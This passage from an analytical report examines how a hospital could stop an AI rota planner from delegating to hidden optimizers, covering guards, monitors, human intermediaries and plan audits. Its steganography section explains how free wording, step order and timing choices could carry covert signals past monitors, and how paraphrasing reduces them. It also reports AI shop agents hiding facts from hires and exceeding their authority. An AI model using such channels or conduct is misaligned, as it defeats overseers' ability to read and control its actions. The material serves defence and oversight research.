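More refined guards use approximations that err in only one direction. *Abstract interpretation*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, replaces exact values with descriptions that always include the true value. Suppose a program reads a number from 0 to 6, adds it to 8, later subtracts it, and starts a shift at the resulting hour. The shift always starts at 8:00. A guard that tracks only ranges computes a range of 8 to 14 after the addition and 2 to 14 after the subtraction. If the hospital forbids shifts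 that start before 6:00, the guard blocks this harmless program, but it will never pass a program that breaks the rule.

A guard against agents could track information instead of numbers, blocking every plan in which the waiting-time report can influence the rota. An agent that adjusts the rota in response to waits needs that connection, so the guard would catch every such agent as long as the plan described every route the information could take. It would also block plans that use the simple program that adds a doctor whenever last week's queue passed forty patients, and plans in which a manager reads the report and moves one shift.

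A supplier might claim that its guard is sound but less strict. Amer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can check every such claim if the policy forbids infinitely many texts. Consider a guard that passes a text of n characters only if computation e finishes within n steps. If e never finishes, the guard blocks everything and is sound. If e finishes, the guard passes every text beyond a certain length, including forbidden ones. So checking whether this guard is sound means solving the halting problem for e. The supplier may still be able to prove that one particular guard is sound, as anyone can for the guard that blocks everything.

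Over-blocking can also do harm, and Amer and colleagues devote much of their paper to this point. A blocked text may contain a warning or a remedy. If the guard rejects the only workable plan for an influenza outbreak, patients suffer even though the guard works as its designers intended. If the hospital required a sound guard to pass every permitted plan whose loss could do harm, whichever plan that turned out to be, the guard would have to be exact, which is impossible here. A sound guard may still be able to pass at least one adequate plan for each need.

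### Plans that come with a proof

The hospital could also require the planner to submit each plan with a formal proof that the plan starts no agent. The guard would only check the proof. Finding a proof can take years, but checking one is mechanical, because each line must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea for software under the name *proof-carrying code*. A guard that blocks every plan without a valid proof is sound if the proof system is, however the planner found the proof.

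Whatever system of rules the hospital chose, some harmless plans would have no proof that they are harmless. If every harmless plan had one, a program could judge any plan by simulating it while going through all possible proofs one by one. If the plan were harmful, the simulation would eventually reach the harmful action. If it were harmless, the search would eventually find the proof. The program would then decide the question for every plan, which the two-line plan shows is impossible. But the planner needs only one good plan that it can prove harmless, so the missing proofs may matter very little.

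A more serious limit is that a proof about a plan needs premises about whoever or whatever carries it out. It is easy to prove that "move the second shift to 11:00" starts no agent if the rota software does only what it is specified to do. A proof for "engage a contractor" would need a premise about what contractors do. The guard can check the reasoning but not whether the premise is true. A planner that could choose its own premises could prove almost anything, so the hospital has to write them.

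As a related method, Melo and colleagues propose building systems only from parts already proved safe, joined in ways that keep the whole system safe. They also describe a filter that works for any system that always halts and needs no proof about the system itself. A *judge* function tests each output, and the filter replaces any output that fails with a default known to pass. In the hospital, the filter could replace any rejected rota with last week's. This guarantees that every rota the staff receive passes the judge's test, but somebody has to write a judge that captures what the hospital wants.

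Melo and colleagues warn that running a language model in a loop can undo the guarantee. A model with a fixed limit on its output always halts, but a program that keeps calling it may not, and a judge that examines one output at a time does not evaluate the series. They propose forcing the whole system to stop, for example with a counter that makes every output final after a set number of rounds. The weekly calls to the planner form such a loop, and a limit on the number of calls also forces it to stop.

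### Stopping actions instead of predicting them

A monitor checks each action just before a program takes it, so it doesn't have to predict anything. Amer and colleagues prove a theorem for monitors that parallels the one for guards. For a rule that stays broken once a sequence of actions has broken it, an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether a given finite sequence of actions breaks the rule.

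A monitor that watches a plan run can easily enforce a list of forbidden actions. Suppose the hospital forbids anyone to give a new program permission to change the rota. A guard that reads the two-line plan has to determine whether e halts. A monitor can let e run indefinitely and step in only if somebody then tries to connect O to the rota. It blocks every such attempt and never interrupts a plan that doesn't make one. A monitor can also enforce limits on totals. If the limit is forty borrowed shifts a year, it counts them and blocks the forty-first.

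The monitor has to detect every relevant action and be able to stop it before it takes effect. If a ward keeps a second rota on paper, the rota software can't enforce the limit there. The hospital also has to name the harmful actions in advance, in terms the monitor can recognise.

The old problem returns if the forbidden action is delivering a text. Suppose the rule forbids sending a contractor any instructions that would lead to an optimizer. Before the email goes out, the monitor must judge what the contractor would do with it, which puts the monitor in the same position as a guard. Amer and colleagues prove that no monitor can be exact if the policy on the delivered texts is undecidable. But if the contractor later has to make every change through the hospital's rota software, the monitor can let the email go and check the changes instead.

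The hospital could not list running an agent as a single action. An optimizer that moves one shift by an hour each week performs the same actions as a clerk who follows a timetable. A monitor that checks each move would pass both, but it can enforce a limit on how many shifts either of them moves.

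## Plans that make people or organisations do the optimizing

The hospital can use its own staff, instead of a computer, to search for a better rota. A plan can give each of them a small rule, so that together they carry out a search that none of them knows about. Or it can give a group of people a target, a budget and regular figures, and let them work out how to reach the target. Only the second plan delegates in the sense used so far, but either can create an agent.

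### Following rules without knowing their purpose

In *The Game* (1961), a short story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov, some 1,400 young mathematicians fill a stadium and pass numbers to their neighbours following simple rules. The next day their professor reveals that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian, though none of them knows Portuguese.

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), the philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China linked by radio. Each person does the job of one small part of a brain, and together they control an artificial body for an hour. John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) uses only one person, a man who knows no Chinese. He sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by looking up the symbols in an English rule book.

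All three examples belong to an argument about whether running the right program is enough for thought or experience. The hospital can ignore that dispute because the examples rely on a less controversial fact, that people can carry out a procedure correctly without knowing its purpose or even its subject.

A hospital version needs four people. Each Monday, a clerk writes last week's average wait on a card. A second clerk compares it with the previous card and sends out a green slip if the average has fallen and a red slip if it has not. A secretary moves a pin one place along a numbered strip, keeping the same direction as last time after a green slip and reversing it after a red one. A porter takes the pin's number to the rota desk, which starts the doctors' second shift at that hour.

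The pin moves towards the hour with the shortest wait and then stays near it. Like the clerk with the pebbles, the four people and their strip are an agent, but their search is divided so that nobody sees all of it. If the board asked what the job was for, the secretary could honestly answer that it involves moving a pin.

Real staff get bored and make mistakes, unlike the perfect instruction-followers in the theorem by Amer and colleagues. But later paper slips usually make up for a wrong one.

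### The improvement office

A planner is more likely to set a target, because that takes less writing and makes use of what people know. Suppose it replaces step 5 with this:

> Set up an improvement office with three staff and a budget of £200,000. Every fortnight the office tries two changes to the way the departments handle patients and adopts whichever gives the shorter wait. Its target is an average wait of 120 minutes.

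If each round cuts the wait by 4 per cent, the first saves 9.6 minutes and the seventeenth about five. After 17 rounds the average is 240 × 0.96¹⁷, or about 120 minutes. Seventeen fortnightly rounds take 34 weeks, so nine of the year's 26 rounds can fail without missing the deadline. Real gains would probably be less steady, with the easy ones coming first.

The text contains no code, no reference to the planner and no banned word. Hospitals already run cycles like this, called "plan, do, study, act", and a board would probably approve an improvement office more readily than "a system that keeps adjusting the rota". But the office chooses its changes for their effect on waits, and the text puts no more limits on what it may change than step 5 did.

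The office can also go wrong without anyone meaning to cheat. Suppose it tries a new triage form in one department and moves the registration desk in another, so that patients there register after seeing the triage nurse. The second department now registers patients eight minutes later, so its recorded wait falls by eight minutes, although patients spend just as long in the building. If the new form saves only five minutes, the office adopts the desk change in good faith. Over a year it may adopt several changes like this, because it compares only recorded waits, which fall whether patients are seen sooner or registered later.

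England did something close to this in the early 2000s, when the government told emergency departments to deal with patients within four hours and left the means largely to the hospitals. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) collects reports of how some of them responded. Hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring their performance. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident that the department could see them in time. Recorded waits improved a great deal, but Bevan and Hood could not establish how much of the improvement was genuine.

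### When a group counts as an agent

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are literally agents. In their account, an agent represents how things are, is motivated towards how they should be, and acts to make them that way. Although only its members think, an office that reads the waiting times, has a target and changes the departments' routines meets these conditions, provided that it can hold a consistent set of views.

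Consistency is harder than it sounds. Suppose the three members of the office agree to adopt a change only if it shortened waits and was also safe:

| | Did it shorten waits? | Was it safe? | Adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but a majority believes that the change passed each test, and a majority still rejects it. To act coherently, the office needs a procedure. It might vote only on the two tests and let the results settle the decision, and so adopt a change that two of its three members would have turned down. List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitudes are not a simple function of what its members think about the same question. A board that interviewed the members one by one could therefore be misled about what the office will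 do.

The members can also be replaced. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) recalls the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen's warning, forty years ago, that a company could perhaps lose all its human members without anyone noticing, because its products and paperwork would look the same. The improvement office could replace its three staff with AI agents one at a time and still send the board the same reports, while trying hundreds of changes in the time people need to try two.

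### Why the hospital cannot ban discretion

The designers might respond by banning any step that leaves someone a choice of means. That ban would rule out even step 3, which opens a minor-injuries desk staffed by two nurses. If a child arrives with a sprained wrist and a slight headache after a fall, a nurse has to decide whether the injury is minor. A plan that settled every such case in advance would have to describe every patient.

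Economists have a theory about who decides what instructions don't cover. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart observe that a contract covering every circumstance would cost too much to write, so somebody must have the right to decide whatever the actual contract leaves open. They call this right *residual control* and identify it with ownership of the assets involved. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), by Hart and John Moore, extends the theory to employees. Workers have reason to consider the interests of whoever owns the equipment they need, because the owner can deny them access to it.

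The same sentence in a plan, "A contractor adjusts the rota each week", can therefore describe very different arrangements. If the contractor owns the rota software, the contractor decides how it should respond to an influenza outbreak, unless the contract covers influenza. If the hospital owns the software, the hospital can overrule the contractor or revoke the contractor's access.

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole challenged the theory of incomplete contracts in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999). They showed that two parties who cannot describe future events, but can foresee how those events might affect their payoffs, can sometimes write a contract that works as well as a complete one. The contract requires them to report what has happened once they know. This is a serious objection to the economics, but it does not show that the ban would work, because somebody still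 has to look at the situation and report it, and the proof assumes people who calculate far better than a hospital's managers do.

Some discretion is unavoidable, so the designers have to decide who gets it, over what, and within what limits. The nurse at the desk is trained for the task and judges one patient at a time with colleagues nearby, while the improvement office makes rules that apply to every patient for months. The board could let the office move shifts by up to two hours, give it no control over registration or the recording of waits, and close it after a year unless the board votes to renew it. The office could still try many useful changes within those limits.

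### Formal and real authority

The board could also keep the last word by approving every change itself. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish the right to decide, which they call *formal authority*, from effective control over decisions, or *real authority*. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. A superior who knows the options chooses among them. One who doesn't know them approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because picking at random could be disastrous. The subordinate's real authority is therefore

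(1 − E) · e.

Suppose the board signs every approved change but understands one proposed change in ten, while the office understands nine in ten. The board then makes 10 per cent of the decisions, the office makes 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent, and in the remaining 9 per cent nobody knows enough to change anything.

How much this matters depends on how well the two sides' aims agree. Let α be the probability that the office's favourite option is also the board's. The board gets its own favourite with probability E + (1 − E) · e · α, which is 83 per cent if α is 0.9 and about 51 per cent if α is 0.5. The board can raise E by studying more proposals, but Aghion and Tirole show that this lowers e, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to look for good ideas.

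If the office takes its own proposals from the planner, the planner gets most of the real authority, even though the hospital's organisation chart doesn't show it. A manager's signature changes little if the manager has no time to study the proposal. Amer and colleagues also argue that a human approval step alone is not responsible oversight, and call for people with the information, time and authority to challenge a result.

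### AI systems as managers

Some AI systems already assign tasks to people. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and asked Andon Labs staff to restock the shelves. It lost money, most sharply on metal cubes that it sold for less than it had paid. Anthropic still concluded that "AI middle-managers are plausibly on the horizon", because it expected better tools and models to fix many of the mistakes.

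Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that used newer models and gave Claudius a boss, another AI agent that set targets such as selling 100 items in a week. After the boss arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which also gave away revenue. The boss approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Sales and profits improved in this phase, but Anthropic suspects this happened despite the boss. Fixed procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer, were among the changes that helped most.

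A plan that sets a target does not always beat a plan made of steps, because the result depends on who receives the target and whether they stick to it. In Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), one agent seemed to give profit less weight than the "trust" and "business" scores that a customer had asked it to put in every message.

Andon Labs then tried the arrangement with employees. It rented a shop in San Francisco for $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a credit card and the job of running the business, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The shop has the same structure as the improvement office, with a goal, a budget and feedback from sales.

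Luna hired people through ordinary channels. The company's own account, quoted in The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans*, claims that Luna had job listings online within five minutes. It interviewed applicants by phone, offered jobs to about half of them and ended up with two employees. Some applicants did not realise they were talking to AI. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna did not mention at the outset that it would be their only boss. Felix Johnson, whom it hired, asked whether he would speak to a human during the interviews, and Luna said no. An agent at a café run by the same company also recruited a barista without help, from the job listing to the offer, according to Fortune (2026).

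Luna was a poor optimizer. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, citing a *New York Times* article, reports that it was down $62,000 after four months. It had approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. One employee said, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation."

Luna recommended dismissing an employee, and people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the dismissal, although the news that spread in August 2026 was that Luna had fired someone (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and it recommended the dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and assess whether the employee was still suitable.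 Andon Labs also employs all the staff itself, with guaranteed pay. The case shows that an AI agent can recruit people with only plain text and a phone line, but it is poor evidence that one can run an organisation alone, because people at the company kept stepping in.

### Hiring people by the task

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for single jobs. Its founder describes the aim as "turning humans into API's endpoints" in *RentAHuman*, a profile by the start-up investor Y Combinator. An endpoint is an address where a program sends a request and gets back a result. People on the site are interpreters in much the same sense as Dneprov's mathematicians.

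Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 jobs visible on the site on 20 February. Ninety-nine had come through channels meant for programs. People can use these channels too, so this does not prove that AI agents posted the jobs. The site's records labelled the poster as human for 300 of the 303 jobs, including all 99. Workers see the task description but not the task's purpose, and they cannot reliably tell who or what is hiring them.

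It is doubtful that AI agents have commissioned much work this way. The platform claims more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST, and the median job in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample had 29 applications. But only 37 jobs counted as completed, and 35 of those had no worker on record. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes a WIRED reporter's two days on the site. Semafor mentions one apparent success, in which an agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

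*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, points out that an agent could also hire people through established platforms such as Upwork. A guard that blocked the name RentAHuman would therefore achieve very little.

Mehta and Deshkumar also tried filtering the job descriptions. They found jobs that asked for fake accounts, impersonation and other abuses, and wrote seven rules that flagged 52 of the 303 jobs with one false alarm. However, they wrote the rules after labelling the same jobs by hand, so the test does not show how well the rules would work against a poster who knew them. The rules would also be unlikely to catch a harmful project made up of innocent errands.

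### Whether people would notice, refuse and report

Unlike a scheduling program, people can notice that a plan is going wrong, refuse to continue and report it. This worked twice in Project Vend. An engineer suggested that Claudius fix a price now for onions to be bought in January, and both AI agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to recruit that person as a security officer for $10 an hour. Claudius dropped the idea after a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone and that the rate was below California's minimum wage.

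Both times, a bystander stepped in. The bystander could read the exchange on the company's chat system, knew the relevant rule and risked nothing by mentioning it. Hospital staff are in a similar position when a single step is plainly harmful. The first nurse to read an order to leave the resuscitation room empty at night would probably stop it.

Dividing a harmful plan among many people makes the harm harder for each of them to see, but it also increases the number who might see it. Suppose the plan has ten parts, each assigned to a different person. If each person has a 20 per cent chance of recognising the problem from their own part, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. If each has a 2 per cent chance, it falls to 18 per cent. A nurse who sees the night shift shrink may well object, but a clerk who moves the registration desk has little reason to.

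People who understand the harm may still go along with it if somebody else performs the worst part. In the experiments that Stanley Milgram described in *Obedience to Authority* (1974), an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what looked like electric shocks. When the volunteers pressed the switch themselves, 26 of 40 continued to the highest voltage. When another person pressed it and the volunteer only helped with the procedure, 37 of 40 did. But when two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused first, only 4 of 40 continued to the end. Critics have questioned how many volunteers believed the shocks were real, so the exact figures deserve caution. Still, the last result suggests that hospital staff, who work side by side and can see each other refuse, are more likely to refuse than people on a website who never meet.

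Incentives also affect the two groups differently. On a website, when someone refuses a job, the next applicant can take it. Even if each of 29 applicants had a 90 per cent chance of refusing a job after reading it closely, the chance that at least one accepted would be 95 per cent. Refusal stops the job only if someone also reports it and the site takes it down. The staff of the improvement office see much more of the plan and are best placed to notice that waiting time is now counted from a later point. But the board judges them by the waiting time, so they lose the most by mentioning it.

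A planner can also give reasons for its instructions, as in "Move the registration desk behind triage, to protect patients' privacy." That reason sounds considerate and may be true. Pressure is cruder and can backfire. When the WIRED reporter hesitated over a $110 job delivering flowers, an agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours, which put him off. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2025) reports that its researchers found workers strongly prefer a human manager when they want empathy, but care less whether the manager is human for routine matters such as delivery orders and requests for time off. Most of a hospital plan is routine in this sense. How managers present the system also matters. A study covered by Allwork.Space's *Treating AI Like A Coworker May Be Making Employees Less Accountable* (2026) found that workers were more likely to miss errors and shift responsibility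 when companies presented AI tools as employees instead of software.

If staff refuse a step, waits stay long, so a planner that predicts refusals will rank plans that include it lower. Staff who are willing to refuse therefore protect patients from the harms they can recognise. But, as with a guard, the planner still picks the best-scoring plan that staff will carry out, and that plan may do harm that they do not see or can explain away.

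*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, calls for experiments that measure whether a person detects a planted error, and how supervision changes with fatigue and the number of tasks to watch. The hospital could run one cheaply by slipping the change to the registration desk into a practice plan, giving its parts to different staff, and counting how many of them report the change before it is due to start.

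## Delegation hidden in the wording of a plan

Staff and guards can object only to what they can read in a plan. Suppose the planner writes forty steps that open desks and move shifts, none of which mentions delegation. The planner could still delegate the rota to an AI agent elsewhere in the hospital by using the choice between "start the shift" and "begin the shift" as a signal to take over, and nobody could point to the step that does it.

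*Steganography* is hiding a message so that other readers do not notice it exists. It requires free choices in the visible text and a recipient who can decode them.

### The prisoners' problem

In 1983 Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories described two prisoners who want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters only if he can read everything in them, so they have to hide their plans in letters that look harmless to him.

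*On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) explains the story's serious purpose. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. The sensors were to report, for example, the number of missiles but not their location, and each country had to be sure that the other's equipment was not secretly sending anything else.

Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, reduced the idea to a single choice. Suppose every permitted message has two equivalent forms. The country hosting the sensor can decode either form and will find the message it expected. The intended receiver, who holds extra keys, can also tell which form the sender chose, and so learns one extra *bit*, the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely options. The message itself hides nothing, because the extra bit is in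 the choice of form.

### Counting the free choices

If each of the forty steps has four interchangeable phrasings, each choice carries two bits, and the plan carries 80. The order of the steps can add about 22 bits if ten of them do not depend on each other, because those ten can appear in 3,628,800 orders.

Eighty bits is the size of ten typed characters. A 300-line program with 30 characters per line takes up 72,000 bits, so the planner would need 900 plans of 80 bits each to transmit it. Even if the planner could compress the program to a fifth of its length, it would still need 180 plans.

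But pointing to a program that already exists takes far less information. Twenty bits are enough to pick one item from a list of a million, so the order of the ten steps alone could identify the program. The visible plan would then have the same effect as the line "install the supplier's current rota package", without naming the package.

These counts are upper limits, because a sender who uses every free choice may give the message away. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, a revision of a paper from 1998, defines precisely what it means for a message to escape notice. The warden knows how often innocent letters use each wording and has to decide whether a given letter is innocent. Let P(x) be the probability that an innocent text has the wording x, and Q(x) the probability that a text with a hidden message has it. The security of the system depends on the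 *relative entropy*

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂ (P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum covers all possible wordings. If D is zero, the two kinds of text are equally likely to have any given wording, and the warden can only guess. If D is at most ε, a warden who never accuses an innocent writer misses a hidden message with a probability of at least 2^(−ε). For ε = 0.1, that is 93 per cent. Cachin also requires that the recipient actually learns something from the text.

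In practice, four phrasings are rarely equally common. Suppose the planner normally uses one phrasing 70 per cent of the time and each of the other three 10 per cent. A plan with no hidden message then contains the most common phrasing about 28 times in forty steps, but a plan that uses all 80 bits contains it only about ten times. D is 0.64 bits per step, or about 26 bits for the whole plan, and anyone who counted the phrasings would notice. An undetectable message has to leave the usual frequencies unchanged, which limits it to 1.36 bits per step, or 54 bits for the whole plan instead of 80.

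This check requires a record of innocent plans, and the hospital may not have one. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out that collecting innocent texts from a language model is circular, because someone would first have to know which texts hide a message. Normal text also differs from model to model.

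### No decoder, no delegation

A nurse opens the desk at the same time whether the plan uses "begin" or "start". The 80-bit hidden message can have an effect only if some recipient knows the code, receives the original wording and can act on what it finds.

Glukhov and colleagues prove that a filter without information about how the recipient decodes a text cannot separate permitted from forbidden content, so it must pass everything or nothing. The proof allows for any possible decoding, but a hospital can list its interpreters and find out which of them will see the plan.

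The prisoners could agree on a code before their arrest. A planner and an agent on the rota might share a code if one company trained them together, or if they are copies of one model. Anderson and Petitcolas show that in theory a public key can replace a shared secret, but the recipient still has to look for a message.

The planner itself may be the most likely decoder. If the hospital includes last week's plan in each Monday's call, this week's planner reads text that an identical system wrote. The hospital can prevent this by supplying only the current rota and the waiting times. The planner could still leave traces in the rota, but a rota offers fewer free choices than prose.

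A search might also find a code that nobody agreed on, because agents can react unpredictably to small changes of wording, as Anthropic's subagents did. If an AI agent was going to carry out the plan, and the planner compared thousands of phrasings by their predicted effect on the waits, the planner might choose one that happens to carry a message only for that agent, making it do more than the text asks.

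Anwar and colleagues propose testing for a decoder by comparing two readers of equal ability. One is the suspected recipient, and the other is a trusted system that does not know the code. Each performs a task with and without the text. The *steganographic gap* is

1 − (gain of the trusted reader) / (gain of the suspected recipient).

Suppose the plan helps the suspected agent cut the wait in a simulated hospital by 20 minutes, but helps the trusted agent cut it by only five. The gap is 0.75, so three quarters of the plan's usefulness is available only to the suspected agent.

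In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to use code words while tracking a series of coin flips. The gap between the two readers was 0.92 when the trusted reader had learned none of the code words, 0.29 when it had learned a smaller set of them, and about zero when both readers were the same model. Giving the trusted reader more time to reason also narrowed the gap, because it worked out the code more often.

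The test has limits that would matter to a hospital. It has to run in a simulation, since nobody would let a suspected agent act on the real rota. The message also has to take effect before the test ends, so a test in June will show no gap if the agent is waiting until December. The result depends on the task too, because a text may hide a great deal that is relevant to one question but nothing relevant to another. The comparison can also mislead if the trusted reader is less able. Anwar and colleagues measured gaps below zero with a weaker reader, since that reader had more to gain from any help.

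### Fixed formats and independent rewriting

The hospital can also remove the free choices. Prescribing one phrasing for each action removes the 80 bits carried by the forty choices of wording. Sorting the ten independent steps by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, removes the other 22 bits. Standard forms do both and make plans easier to read.

Even when the wording is fixed, the content of a plan can carry hidden information. If a shift could start equally well at any minute from 10:45 to 11:14, the starting time offers thirty choices and can carry almost five bits, more than twice as much as the four phrasings. Rounding all times to the nearest half hour removes those choices. If four wards are equally suitable for a trial, the choice of ward can carry two bits, which the hospital can remove by drawing lots. Anderson and Petitcolas argue that, in general, a warden who knows all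 the equivalent versions of a message can replace the sender's choices with random ones and block the channel completely. They add that this is much harder when the choices are part of the content, such as the towns in which a story takes place.

When a plan is in free prose, someone other than its writer can reword it. Postal censors did this in the twentieth century. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the reply was "is father dead or deceased?" Changing one word destroyed the hidden message and also revealed that it existed.

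Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured how much hidden information survives when a second language model rewrites the text. They built the strongest codes they could, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the answers, and counted the bits a decoder could still recover. When the paraphrasing model kept only what was relevant to the question, and unusual answers incurred a penalty, no code carried more than about three bits per kilobyte of text. A forty-step plan with a hundred characters per step is about four kilobytes, so its 80 hidden bits would shrink to about 12, which is still enough to pick one program from a list of 4,096.

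This measurement used 2023 models. *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (2026) reports a less reassuring result. Rewriting reduced the hidden content from about 39 bits per kilobyte to about 14. If the hospital's rewriting removed the same share, about 29 of the 80 bits would survive. The two results come from different codes and different kinds of text, so neither predicts what would happen to a hospital plan. But both suggest that rewriting reduces the capacity for hidden content without reliably eliminating it. Rewriting also leaves the steps in their original order, so the hospital still has to sort them.

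The rewriter has to be independent of the planner, because a copy of the planner might recognise the code and preserve it. Roger and Greenblatt therefore used a weaker model as the rewriter, though a weaker model may change details that matter. In their tests, rewriting barely affected the quality of answers to mathematics questions, but lowered it by 8 per cent on a broad mix of other requests. A careless paraphrase of "discharge patients before noon" could harm a hospital more than the hidden message would, so somebody should compare the two versions before staff use the new one.

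A rewriter can also make a hidden message readable instead of deleting it. Anwar and colleagues trained one on the coin-flip texts to narrow the gap between the two readers without changing the first reader's answers. The gap almost disappeared, mainly because the trusted reader could now use the hidden message. This would be better for the hospital, because the board would see what the planner was passing on.

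### Limiting the length of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke, who proposed the counterfactual oracle, also describe a *low-bandwidth oracle*. Its designers estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allow only shorter answers. At the extreme, the oracle gives a one-bit answer, yes or no. A planner that may only pick one of 200 approved rotas has no wording to vary, and its answer carries at most about 7.6 bits.

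But the limit has to cover the whole series of answers. Fifty-two weekly choices from the 200 rotas carry 397 bits a year, almost five times as many as the forty-step plan. A limit of four calls a year reduces this to 31 bits. A sender can also split something forbidden across several permitted plans, although Glukhov and colleagues note that someone then has to know how to combine the parts. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore let only the current answer count towards the oracle's score.

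K is hard to estimate because it depends on what is already in place to receive the message. A message describing a new optimizer needs thousands of bits, while one selecting an installed program needs perhaps twenty. If a program is already waiting for a signal, a single "yes" is enough, and limiting the message's length won't help. The hospital would have to find that program and should ask who installed it, because the delegation happened when it was installed.

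### How likely a planner is to do this

Delegation is currently much less likely to come through hidden wording than through ordinary prose. Any competent manager can carry out the plain order to set up an improvement office, and a faithful paraphrase keeps that order intact. Ranking plans by predicted waits does not favor a coded message over a plain one as long as the plain one passes the guard.

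The evidence about models supports the same conclusion. Roger and Greenblatt had to train GPT-3.5 on 2,000 examples before it could use their simple code, and two of their six training runs failed. In April 2026, Anwar and colleagues described the steganographic abilities of current models as "nascent", but they based that judgement on studies from 2025, so it may understate what the newest models can do. They also had to simulate hidden reasoning to test their method.

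If the hospital blocked every open form of delegation but left AI agents in charge of the rota, a coded message would become more likely, because it might be among the nearest plans that still work. Roger and Greenblatt also warn that a model can learn to hide its reasoning if training rewards correct results but penalises some of the steps that lead to them. A planner rewarded for short waits and penalised whenever the guard blocks a plan would be under similar pressure.

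Standard forms and sorted steps take so little effort that the hospital may as well use them now. Rewriting every plan is harder to justify unless an AI agent will read the result. Before rewriting them, the hospital should check which programs receive the planner's text and can also change the rota. If there are none, no program can act on a hidden message, and any delegation has to be in words that people can read.

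## Auditing what each step would set in motion

Once the hospital has checked that no program can act on a hidden message in the planner's text, any delegation left in a plan is in ordinary words. A plan auditor can then trace what those words would lead to, relying on the hospital's contracts, access rights and staff list as much as on the plan.

### The procedure

An auditor goes through the plan one step at a time and does the following:

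1. Expand the step until it is clear who or what would carry it out.
2. Ask whether that executor would act differently if its actions had different effects.
3. Record the goal the step gives the executor, the feedback the executor would get, its resources, how long it would run, whether it could delegate further, and who could stop it.
4. Permit the step, bound it by adding limits, or reject it.

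Expansion comes first because many sentences do not name an executor. "Improve the flow of patients" might turn out to mean hiring a consultancy that would use its own forecasting program. The auditor would then have to examine both. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes a similar rule for AI agents that assign work to each other or to people. An agent may hand over a task only if somebody can check the result precisely. If a task is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the agent splits it into smaller tasks.

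They also distinguish *atomic execution*, in which the executor follows a strict specification for a narrow task, from *open-ended delegation*, in which it may break up the objective and pursue goals it sets itself. If an executor is asked to find other executors, the auditor expands the step again and starts a record for each new executor. If nobody can say who the executor will be, the auditor should treat the step as unlimited delegation.

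The record in the third stage resembles a contract. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for controlling what AI agents may do, treats delegation as a contractual relationship that defines who may act for whom, under what constraints and for what purposes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds questions from older work on computer security, such as how many times an executor may pass on its authority and how to revoke it. It describes the usual failure as *authority drift*, in which the permission in use when someone acts is broader, harder to trace or longer-lasting than the one first granted. This would happen if the board let the improvement office move shifts and a contractor hired by the office ended up with a password for the whole rota.

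### The causal test for agency

The question in the second stage comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

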